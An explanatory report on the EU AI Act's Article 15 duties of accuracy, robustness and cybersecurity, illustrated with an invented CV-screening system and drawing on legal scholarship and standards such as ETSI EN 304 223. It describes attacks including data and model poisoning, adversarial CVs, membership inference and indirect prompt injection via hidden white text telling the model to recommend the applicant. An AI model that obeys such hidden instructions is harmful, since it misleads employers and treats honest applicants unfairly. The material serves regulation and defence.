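# Security by design and consistent performance as cybersecurity requirements for AI systems

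## The AI Act's security and consistency duty, and the terms needed to read it

Article 15(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires whoever builds a high-risk AI system to design it for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Such systems must also "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets transparency rules for some others, and places most of its requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university.

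Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is how often a system gets the answer right. Robustness concerns unintended problems, such as the errors, faults and unexpected situations in Recital 75, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks by malicious third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities (Recital 76). What level of each is "appropriate" remains open to dispute. Nolte, Rateike and Finck observed in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that legal scholars examined the Act's language on explainability and fairness first and paid little attention to these requirements.

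The duty in Article 15 applies to AI systems, not to models on their own. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the model together with its data stores, interfaces, software and connected tools. Article 55 sets separate obligations for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk.

The duty covers design and development, so a provider cannot meet it by adding protection after the product is finished. The corresponding engineering practice, security by design, makes security a requirement from the first design decision so that it does not depend on later fixes. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) interpret all of the Act's high-risk requirements this way in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.

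### Paragraphs 2 to 5

Paragraph 2 binds the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than companies. The Commission must work with bodies that specialise in benchmarking and in metrology, the science of measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. In Recital 74, the legislators refer to EU law on legal metrology, which aims to keep measurements accurate and commercial transactions fair. The parallel with AI is slightly inexact, because people have agreed on what a kilogram is but not on what makes a good shortlist of job applicants.

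Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Recital 74 adds that providers should give deployers this information in a form that is easy to understand and free of misleading statements. In an example used throughout, with invented details and figures, a company sells a system that screens job applications using a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language). Its instructions declare an accuracy of 92%, measured by agreement with trained recruiters. This means that the system and the recruiters reach the same verdict on 92 of every 100 test applications. Without the metric, a buyer could easily misread the figure as the share of recommended candidates who would do the job well. The figure also does not identify the applicants in the other eight cases.

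Paragraph 4 on robustness requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly where people or other systems interact with it. Providers may use technical redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies appear or when the system leaves boundaries set in advance. The screening system might, for example, stop scoring when it receives a scanned CV it cannot read reliably, and pass the file to a recruiter.

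The same paragraph has a special rule for systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to Article 15, gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against applicants from one demographic group, so that fewer of them get jobs. If the company then retrains the system on those outcomes, the new version learns from the old one's bias and may amplify it, even though nobody has attacked the system.

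Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (also called model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A filter that blocks suspicious inputs would therefore meet only part of the duty, since the provider also has to detect an attack that gets through and deal with its effects. The word "include" leaves the list open, so an attack that the legislators did not name can still fall under the general duty to resist.

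### Which systems, which companies and from what date

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, and that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are one example. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

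Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, expressly including those that analyse and filter job applications. The screening system is therefore high-risk by default. Article 6 exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples, includes interview schedulers and tools that merely organise CVs into a searchable database among the exempt systems. Tools that score and rank candidates stay high-risk even when recruiters can override them, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, and profiling includes automated processing that evaluates a person's performance at work.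 It would be hard to argue that a system that estimates how well a named applicant suits a job does not profile people.

These examples are the Commission's interpretation, and the law may not settle harder cases. Article 6 required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May.

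Much turns on what the company intends the system to do. Under the definitions in Article 3, the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation and also the sales material, so a brochure that promises to "rank your applicants" counts. Article 3 also fixes the two main roles:

- The **provider** develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark.
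- The **deployer** uses the system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

The software company in the example is the provider and is responsible for meeting Article 15. An employer that buys the system is a deployer. Applicants are neither, although they supply most of the system's input and are affected by its output.

The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the wording of Article 15 but postponed its application because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Under the Omnibus, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements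 to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A system whose first unit reaches the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If the company lawfully sells its first copy of the screening system in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 15. This gives providers a slightly awkward incentive to leave old designs unchanged. A routine security fix is presumably not a significant change, but replacing the system's core language model might well be. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

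### Inside the screening system

Punzi and colleagues, who developed their analysis with a partner bank, divide AI-assisted recruitment into five steps, which the invented system follows. Software first parses each CV and job description to extract structured facts, such as qualifications and previous posts. It then encodes these facts as vectors, lists of numbers that let a computer compare texts by meaning. It scores each candidate either by calculating the similarity between the candidate's vector and the job's or by prompting the language model for a recommendation. It then uses the scores to produce a ranked shortlist, and a human recruiter makes the final decision.

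The company licenses a general-purpose language model from another firm and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here past applications with verdicts from trained recruiters. The system also includes a database of applications, a screen for recruiters and a connection to the employer's email. Using a licensed model creates a legal difficulty as well as a technical one. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company selling the finished high-risk system, the "downstream" provider, is responsible for compliance, but the firm that made the model may hold much of the information the provider needs.

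### The pipeline and the attacks on it

A machine learning pipeline is the sequence of steps for building, deploying and retiring a model. An attacker can interfere at nearly every stage.

**Data collection.** The company gathers old applications and the recruiters' verdicts on them. *Data poisoning* means manipulating the data a model learns from in order to change its behaviour. Someone with access to the records might change "reject" verdicts to "invite" for applicants from a particular college, so that the model learns to favour that college.

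**Training.** Article 3 describes training as fitting a system's learnable parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning starts from parameters that somebody else has already fitted, which makes *model poisoning* possible. In model poisoning, someone tampers with a pre-trained component that developers then use to build another model. The new model can inherit the fault even if the developers' own data is clean.

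**Evaluation.** Developers use validation data to adjust the training process, and separate testing data to check independently that the system performs as expected before it goes on the market. The 92% comes from the check on testing data. This check is also the last good opportunity before sale to find *model flaws*, which are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker could exploit. Model flaws appear in a list of attacks, although a flaw can exist without an attacker. A high score on ordinary applications is weak evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned, because a poisoned model may misbehave only on inputs that aren't in the test set.

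**Deployment.** The provider supplies the system, and the employer connects it to its own accounts and databases. Conventional attacks, such as stealing an administrator's password, are typical of this stage, but none of the AI-specific attacks in paragraph 5 is. Under Recital 76, providers should also take the underlying computing infrastructure into account, as appropriate.

In **operation**, the system receives real applications, many from people with a strong interest in the outcome. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model makes a mistake. For example, an applicant might reword a CV until an unsuitable background scores highly. *Prompt injection* places instructions in a model's input to divert it from its intended use. It is indirect when the instructions are hidden in a document or web page that the model reads. An applicant could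 add a line to a CV in white type on a white page, invisible to a recruiter, instructing the model to recommend them. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but the Act's phrase for adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", seems broad enough to cover it.

*Confidentiality attacks* also occur mainly during operation. They extract or infer training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. Recital 76 mentions one type, membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. For the screening system, this could reveal that a named person had applied for a job.

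The system is **retired** when the provider withdraws it or the employer switches it off. But the applications and the model's parameters may remain in backups, and a forgotten copy can leak personal data as easily as a live service.

A later stage can feed back into an earlier one. If the company periodically retrains the model on new applications, the applications it receives during operation become training data. An outsider can then poison the model by submitting enough misleading applications, even without access to the company's database.

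### Three security properties, and why a model is hard to patch

Security specialists usually divide security into three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain the information. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data, or the way the system works, without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Poisoning and adversarial examples mainly damage integrity. The screening system still runs and produces a shortlist, but the wrong people are on it. Flooding the service with thousands of fake applications until it stops responding would damage availability. Paragraph 5 does not name that attack, though its general reference to a system's performance could cover it.

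The three properties come from ordinary computer security, as do many of the defences, including access controls and encryption. While the Act was still a proposal, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued that AI-specific practices are needed alongside existing ones, such as continuous risk management over the system's life. One reason is how a model acquires its behaviour.

Suppose an older screening program contains a rule, written by a programmer, that rejects any CV without the word "degree". Applicants whose CVs say "diploma" complain, so the programmer adds that word to the rule, runs the tests and sends out a patch. Suppose instead that the language model undervalues diplomas. This preference arose from fitting a very large number of parameters to many examples, so there is no single line of code to correct. The same parameters also contribute to judgments about work experience,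 language skills and everything else. The company can retrain or fine-tune the model with better examples, but it cannot be sure in advance that the correction will cover every phrasing of the problem or leave other judgments unchanged. Deleting a poisoned record from the database does not help by itself either, because the parameters already reflect it.

The company can still patch the software around the model in the usual way, and this can often limit the damage. For example, it can strip invisible text from CVs before the model reads them. Changing the model itself is slower and less predictable. The company has to evaluate the model again after each retraining, because the declared 92% applied to the old parameters.

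## What "appropriate", "resilient" and "consistent" require

After the company has retrained its screening model and measured it again, it still has to decide whether the result is good enough. Article 15 sets the standard with the words "appropriate", "resilient" and "consistently", but the Act defines none of them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte, Rateike and Finck, analyses the wording and compares it with what machine learning researchers measure, though some of its interpretations are more convincing than others.

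### Accidents and attacks

The AI Act distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by whether somebody intended the failure. The EU's earlier legal definition of cybersecurity, in the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, is wider. It covers all the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats, meaning any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt them. That would include accidents, such as a flood in a server room, as well as deliberate attacks.

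Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's division artificial and expect it to cause confusion, because Article 42 lets a Cybersecurity Act certificate count towards the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. That suggests the wider definition applies after all. But CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard that two European standards bodies prepared at the Commission's request, uses the narrow one, defining cybersecurity for AI systems in terms of malicious third parties.

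Suppose two applicants send the screening system CVs that contain white text on a white page. One used a template and didn't notice the leftover placeholder text, while the other typed an instruction to the model. The company sees only that both files contain invisible text. If the model misjudges both CVs, the same weakness has caused a robustness failure under paragraph 4 and a cybersecurity failure under paragraph 5.

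The Commission first separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the Act, which moved resilience against attacks to cybersecurity. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission had published ethics guidelines for AI, whose principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attack without mentioning cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper also listed attacks under robustness and accuracy. After the proposal, an amendment that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 still included resistance to malicious third parties in "technical robustness and safety". Recital 27 of the final Act has similar wording, which Nolte and colleagues regard as a leftover from the drafting.

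A technical argument supports treating accidents and attacks separately. Accidents happen more or less at random, so a provider can estimate how often they cause errors from a fair sample of past cases. An attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it. If an odd phrase makes the model fail but appears by chance in only one CV in 100,000, the effect on accuracy is negligible. Once applicants share the phrase online, it could appear in one CV in ten.

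Sorting by intent does not clearly classify deliberate acts by insiders. Suppose a recruiter at the employer quietly rewords a friend's CV before uploading it. The recruiter acts deliberately, so robustness seems the wrong heading, but is hardly an "unauthorised third party" either.

Machine learning researchers use the word "robustness" for two properties. Non-adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep performing when its inputs are noisy or come from a different population than the training data. Adversarial robustness is its resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose. As a rule of thumb, Nolte and colleagues match the first to the Act's "robustness" and the second to its "cybersecurity". The match is loose, since cybersecurity also includes conventional matters such as stolen passwords. A provider should therefore check which kind of robustness researchers tested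 before citing their results as evidence of compliance.

### Is "as resilient as possible" stricter than "resilient"?

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, while paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty concerning errors is stricter. They suggest that it is fair to ask slightly less of providers when it comes to attacks, because errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control and attackers are not.

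The drafting history casts some doubt on this. The Commission's 2021 text required systems to "be resilient" to both errors and attacks. According to EUR-Lex, Parliament's amendment changed the wording for errors to "as resilient as possible" and left the wording for attacks unchanged. Parliament gave no reason in the amendment. It may have wanted to raise the standard, but it may just as well have wanted to lower it, because "shall be resilient", taken literally, would require a result that no provider can guarantee, while "as possible" allows for some errors getting through. On that reading, the clause on attacks is the stricter of the two because it lacks this qualification.

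The argument from control is not very strong either. The screening company cannot stop universities from renaming their degrees or applicants from sending blurred scans, but it can prevent almost all attacks that use invisible text by removing that text from every CV before the model reads it. So the difference in wording is probably a poor reason for a provider to spend less on security than on reliability.

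The two paragraphs differ more plainly in the kinds of measures they mention. Paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Some scholars criticised this omission while the Act was still under negotiation. Training recruiters to report suspicious CVs is an organisational measure, and it would be odd for such training to count under the law as a measure against scanning errors but not against fraud. CEN-CENELEC includes organisational solutions in the scope of its draft, although the annex that recommends specific ones is not binding.

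### How much is appropriate

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as explaining paragraph 1, so an "appropriate" level of robustness means one that is as resilient as possible. Articles 8 and 9 limit this requirement, which would otherwise be open-ended because a company can always pay for another test or backup. Article 8 ties the high-risk requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, and calls for an appropriate balance between measures. The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company's own lost sales do not count.

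A defence might cut the share of successful manipulation attempts from 8% to 2% (illustrative figures) but also make the model reject more CVs by people writing in a second language. Despite improving security, it might upset the balance that Article 9 requires, because it shifts the harm onto applicants who did nothing wrong. Researchers disagree about how often such trade-offs are necessary. Some have found that training a model to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, while others hold that a model can resist attacks without losing that accuracy.

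"Appropriate" protection against attacks cannot mean complete protection, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. The CEN-CENELEC draft is based on the same premise. It also allows a provider to use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission reasoned that any company would have to make sure its product worked anyway, and that the requirement was there to make substandard operators improve. This suggests a level that competent firms already reach, well below the best anyone has achieved. The level can change over time, since Article 9 treats risk management as a continuous process. A defence that was appropriate when the product went on sale can fall short two years later because the state of the art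 has advanced.

Parliament proposed that Article 15 explicitly require "security by design and by default" together with state-of-the-art measures, and that the Act define "state of the art". The final Act includes none of these proposals, so security by design is a matter of interpretation.

### The duty covers the whole system

Most research on robustness tests models, but Article 15 applies to systems. A published result about a language model therefore covers only part of what the screening company has to show. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. They point out that paragraph 5 mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model individually, and that the backups in paragraph 4 make sense only if one part can fail while another keeps working.

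A model's score is not enough to establish the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose the parser extracts the facts correctly from 97% of CVs, and the model reaches the recruiters' verdict on 95% of those CVs. If every parsing error leads to a wrong verdict, the system is right in 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%, of cases. The instructions for use give this figure, not the 95% that would come from testing the model alone.

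Combining the results for individual components is harder when the system is under attack. A filter that removes invisible text makes the system safer than its model alone, while a connection to the employer's email makes it more dangerous, because an attacker who manipulates the model can then make it send messages. Components may also fail together. An unusual page layout might cause the parser to fail and get past the filter at the same time, in which case multiplying their separate failure rates would badly understate the risk. Nolte and colleagues recommend formally describing how the components depend on one another, but they do not propose a method for combining the results. The provider therefore has to test the assembled system as well as its components.

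The firm that supplies the general-purpose model has lighter obligations. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and Nolte and colleagues found no explicit robustness requirement for any general-purpose model. If the licensed model performs poorly on misspelt CVs, the Act leaves the screening company to deal with it. The evidence that "adequate" is a lower standard than "appropriate" is weak, since the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both.

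### Vulnerabilities specific to AI

Paragraph 5 sets a general rule for all vulnerabilities and lists measures for "AI specific" ones, a term the Act again leaves undefined. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with a non-AI one, meaning a program that follows rules written by human experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. A program that has learned its rules from data still counts as AI for this purpose.

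The test works well for an instruction hidden in a CV. If the model were replaced with a program that awards points for listed qualifications, the sentence "recommend this candidate" would have no effect, because it matches nothing on the list. The weakness is therefore AI-specific. An administrator's weak password is not, because it would be just as weak after the replacement.

The test is harder to apply when an applicant hides keywords instead of an instruction, copying every skill in the job advertisement into the CV in white text. The language model may well score this CV too highly. But a program that counts keywords would do so too, perhaps more easily, so by the test the vulnerability is not AI-specific. Yet the CV is clearly an input designed to make the model err, which paragraph 5 lists among the AI-specific attacks. And if the replacement were a program that checks each claimed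 qualification against an official register, the trick would fail and the vulnerability would count as AI-specific. The result depends on which non-AI program one imagines, and Nolte and colleagues offer no rule for choosing. A provider would do better to treat every attack named in paragraph 5 as AI-specific and use the thought experiment only for other attacks.

The label matters more for the standards than for the Act, whose general rule also covers conventional vulnerabilities. CEN-CENELEC limits its draft standard to AI-specific security and leaves the rest to other standards. It defines conventional cybersecurity as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", which does not help much with the white keywords.

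The last item on the Act's list, "model flaws", is the vaguest. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake in the code, whereas the other items on the list are attacks that exploit normal properties of a model that works as its developers built it. Nolte and colleagues found no established meaning for "model flaws" in machine learning, and propose to read it as flaws that enable someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

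This seems to be the best available reading. The term was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, in a shorter list that also mixed attacks with weaknesses. Parliament tried to narrow it to flaws "which could lead to harmful decision-making", but the final Act dropped those words. The draft standard has a separate clause on model flaws, and its introduction refers to their "exploitation", which fits the proposal by Nolte and colleagues. Suppose the screening model gives long CVs slightly higher scores. At first this is a modest accuracy problem. Once applicants find out and start padding their CVs, outsiders are exploiting the flaw, so it also comes under paragraph 5.

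### What "consistently" could mean

High-risk systems must perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues consider two meanings of "lifecycle". It might run from design to disposal, or it might cover only the period of use, which the Act calls "lifetime" in Article 12. They note that Article 2 exempts systems from the requirements during development and testing, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so an early prototype need not perform consistently. The difference in wording may be accidental. The 2021 proposal used "lifecycle" in both Article 12 and Article 15, and Parliament's amendments changed it to "lifetime" only in Article 12.

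The word "consistently" is harder. Researchers often describe how stable a model is by the variance of a performance measure over time, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistent performance. For monthly accuracy figures a₁ to aₙ with an average of ā, the variance is

[(a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (aₙ − ā)²] / n.

The variance is the average of the squared distances between each month's figure and the overall average. Nolte and colleagues add that some variation is unavoidable and that the tolerable amount depends on the context.

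However, variance measures only steadiness. Suppose one version of the screening system agrees with the recruiters in 70%, 70% and 70% of cases over three months, and another in 95%, 91% and 94% (all figures are illustrative). The first has a variance of zero, while the second has an average of 93.3% and a variance of about 2.9. By this measure the first version is perfectly consistent and ranks above the second, although the second was at least 21 points more accurate every month. Paragraph 1 also requires an appropriate level, so the 70% version would probably fail on other grounds. But a definition of consistency that ranks it first is not much use by itself, and needs to include a **minimum level** below which no month may fall.

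Variance also doesn't depend on the order of the monthly figures. Suppose accuracy drops by half a point each month, from 92% in January to 86.5% in December. The variance for the year is about 3.0, practically the same as for the healthy system above. In any three consecutive months it is below 0.2, so a quarterly review would show a very steady system. A minimum level of 85% would not catch the decline either, and by December the 92% in the instructions for use would be wrong by more than five points. A workable definition therefore also needs a **limit on decline**, measured against accuracy at release, because a comparison with the previous month would never show a drop of more than half a point.

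Such a decline can happen even if the model doesn't change. Applicants may learn what kind of CV the system favours and write accordingly, until its scores no longer distinguish good candidates from those who were well advised. The Act's rule on feedback loops explicitly covers only systems that keep learning, but Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 can also require providers of unchanging systems to address such loops, because they reduce accuracy there too.

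An overall figure can also hide what happens to particular groups. For example, a system might assess 1,000 applications a month, 100 of them from people with foreign qualifications, with 92% accuracy for both groups. Some months later, accuracy is 94% for the 900 and 74% for the 100. The system now gets 846 + 74 = 920 verdicts right, so overall accuracy is still 92%, and checks on its variance, minimum level and decline would not detect the change. The definition therefore has to apply to each relevant subgroup as well as to the total. Annex IV of the Act provides some basis for this, since the technical documentation it prescribes includes accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

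For the screening system, the company might promise that monthly accuracy will stay above 90%, never fall more than two percentage points below the figure at release, and stay above 88% for every group named in the documentation, with an allowance for sampling error. Variance would then be used only to detect erratic swings within those limits.

Consistent cybersecurity requires more than a stable score, because attackers keep inventing new methods. If the company runs the same 200 attacks against the system every month and the system always resists 190 of them, the score stays the same but doesn't measure resistance to newer attacks. Since Article 8 refers to the state of the art, the set of test attacks presumably has to change with it. An accurate score may then fall even if the system hasn't changed.

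All these conditions assume that the underlying accuracy figure is meaningful. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that it often isn't for AI agents, systems that pursue goals through many actions with little supervision. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities, and there is no single correct allocation. A consistency measure based on accuracy has the same problem. The objection also partly applies to the screening system. Its accuracy is measured by agreement with recruiters, so it could score consistently well for years even if the recruiters were consistently wrong.

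Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a case in which performance varied by place. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console when it ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*. Its results at Anthropic would not have revealed this problem. The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" emphasizes performance over time, but a provider with many customers also has to ask whether the system performs equally well for each of them.

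### Robustness of what, and to what

A provider that has set its minimum levels still has not specified what the system must withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness means little until one specifies which aspect of performance should remain stable and under which disturbances. The paper starts from the common idea that a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. This leaves much unspecified, including which changes count as small and which outputs matter.

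Whether a system counts as robust can depend solely on the choice of performance measure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 applicants are people the recruiters would invite. The screening system finds 80 of them and wrongly recommends 60 others, so it makes 80 errors and its accuracy is 92%. When the same CVs arrive as poor scans, it finds only 60 of the 100 and still wrongly recommends 60 others, which makes 100 errors and an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy falls by only two points, but recall, the share of suitable candidates the system finds, falls from 80% to 60%. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever measure makes the system look stable.

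Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much the disturbances matter. Both studies used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, and measured how well the model separated diseased from other cases before and after a disturbance.

In the first study, researchers looked for kidney cancer in images of tissue. They tested six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. In the second, researchers looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested whether it still worked on images from the United States, without using any attacks. A hospital that read only "robust" in a brochure would not know which of these tests the product had passed.

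The comparison shows that the word covers very different evidence, but each system may still need more than its own kind of test. A cancer classifier will be used with new scanners and new patient populations, and someone might also have a motive to tamper with X-rays. What the researchers chose to study is a poor guide to what a regulator should require, and Tamponi and colleagues would base that choice on a closer look at the use, the data and the type of model. For text, they mention changes to characters, words and sentences, such as typing errors, substituted words and a different style, all of which a system that reads CVs would encounter every day.

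One proposal is to layer the standards. General ("horizontal") standards would set common principles and terminology for all sectors. Domain-specific standards would list the relevant disturbances, trace their causes and suggest remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice and suitable benchmarks, to which providers could contribute new methods, so that guidance could be updated between revisions of the standards. A standard for recruitment systems, for example, might list poor scans, unfamiliar qualifications and translated CVs as disturbances, and state which performance measures should remain stable under each.

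Current plans are less specific. In 2025 the standards bodies intended to cover accuracy and robustness in one part of a general standard, but they have since separated the two. Work on the robustness part began at DIN, the German standards institute, on 4 August 2026, according to its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*. The accuracy part will not be specific to any sector, according to a summary on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization*, a July 2026 overview from Luxembourg, does not list a recruitment layer among the major projects.

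### The case for general wording

Some of this vagueness comes from the range of systems Article 15 has to cover, which includes pacemakers, exam marking and border control as well as recruitment. A single accuracy threshold would be trivial for some of these and out of reach for others. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 down into 87 requirements and found that only 27 directly address risks peculiar to AI. They also found that Article 15 names individual attacks but gives no comparable detail on accuracy or robustness. They interpret this as a decision to leave the technical content to standards, as EU product law normally does. Their interpretation is inferred from the structure of the text, but it is plausible because experts can revise a standard more easily than Parliament and the member states can amend a law.

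The legislators went into detail only on AI-specific problems, and that list needed revision. The Commission's 2021 version covered data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. In 2023 Parliament added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. The final version still omits prompt injection, which the 2026 draft standard defines in both direct and indirect forms. Equally specific rules for robustness written in 2021 would probably have needed revision too.

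Even so, general wording only postpones the choice of measures and thresholds. The JRC, the Commission's research service, favours a small number of horizontal standards that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both horizontal and that prescriptive. They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies is more demanding, since it calls for at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from to suit their system's purpose. Until such options exist for recruitment, the screening company has to choose its own measures, disturbances and minimum levels. It should record its reasons, because the authority that checks them will have no official figures for comparison either.

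## What the technical standards ask developers and operators to do

For its security measures, at least, the screening company can start from an existing standard. On 8 December 2025, ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies that the EU recognises, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known by its number, EN 304 223. The standard contains 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. It applies to AI systems intended for deployment, including generative ones, but not to systems that academics build only for research. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, is narrower and follows Article 15(5) closely. American and international bodies are working on comparable documents.

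### From British guidance to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as British guidance. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidelines for secure AI system development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The guidelines have separate parts on design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on them. In a consultation between May and August 2024, 80% of respondents supported the plan for a voluntary code, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The UK government then added a principle on the end of a system's life and a role for those who look after data.

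The plan from the outset was to turn the Code into an ETSI standard, and ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025), the specification looked identical to the Code at first glance, and an ETSI spokesperson credited the NCSC and the British technology ministry with the groundwork. The full European Standard of December 2025 keeps the 13 principles and nearly all the wording. Its most useful addition links its roles to those in the AI Act, noting that developers can be providers and system operators can be deployers.

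A company that adopted the Code in early 2025 therefore has little to change, and the UK government (2025) has promised to keep the Code in line with ETSI's version. But the text began as a voluntary British scheme and corresponds only loosely to Article 15. Standards written to support EU law normally include an annex matching their provisions to the law's articles, and this text has none. Following it gives the screening company useful evidence of good practice, but no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

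### Developers, system operators and data custodians

ETSI divides most of the work among three roles:

- **Developers** create or adapt an AI model or system. The screening company is a developer because it fine-tunes the licensed model, and so is the firm that made the model.
- **System operators** deploy a system within their infrastructure, maintain it, or do either for others under contract. The employer is one if it runs the software itself. If it merely logs in to a service that the company hosts, much of this role presumably falls to the company.
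- **Data custodians** control access to the data and its integrity. The employer is custodian of incoming applications, and the company of the old ones it used for fine-tuning.

One organisation can hold several roles. Recruiters are "end-users" and have a duty too, since they must help protect sensitive data from unauthorised access.

Applicants are hard to classify. They don't use the system in the ordinary sense, so they are hardly end-users. ETSI also has a category called "affected entities", but defines it as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. Read literally, this definition excludes applicants, because the system affects them directly. The wording is the same in the British Code and is probably a slip. It matters little, because the only provision that mentions affected entities recommends supporting them during and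 after a security incident.

Developers and operators share several duties. Developers must tell system operators about any threat they find but cannot resolve, and operators must tell end-users. For example, the screening company cannot fully prevent applicants from rewording weak CVs until they score well, so it must warn the employer, which must warn its recruiters. Developers test a system as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and operators test it again, with the developers' support, before deploying it. Developers supply security updates where possible, and operators deliver them.

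Article 15 places the duty on the provider, whereas ETSI's division of responsibilities also gives the employer work. This makes sense because some weaknesses exist only in the employer's own set-up. A provider cannot learn from laboratory tests, for example, that one customer has connected the system to an email account with access to the whole personnel department.

### Five phases of uneven size

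The design phase contains principles 1 to 4, on staff training, designing for security, threat analysis and human responsibility. It starts before the decision to build the system, with a documented assessment of the business problem and the security risks. One provision requires the company to manage the extra risk from model abilities the system doesn't need. For example, if the licensed model can interpret images but the screening system uses only text, the company could switch image input off.

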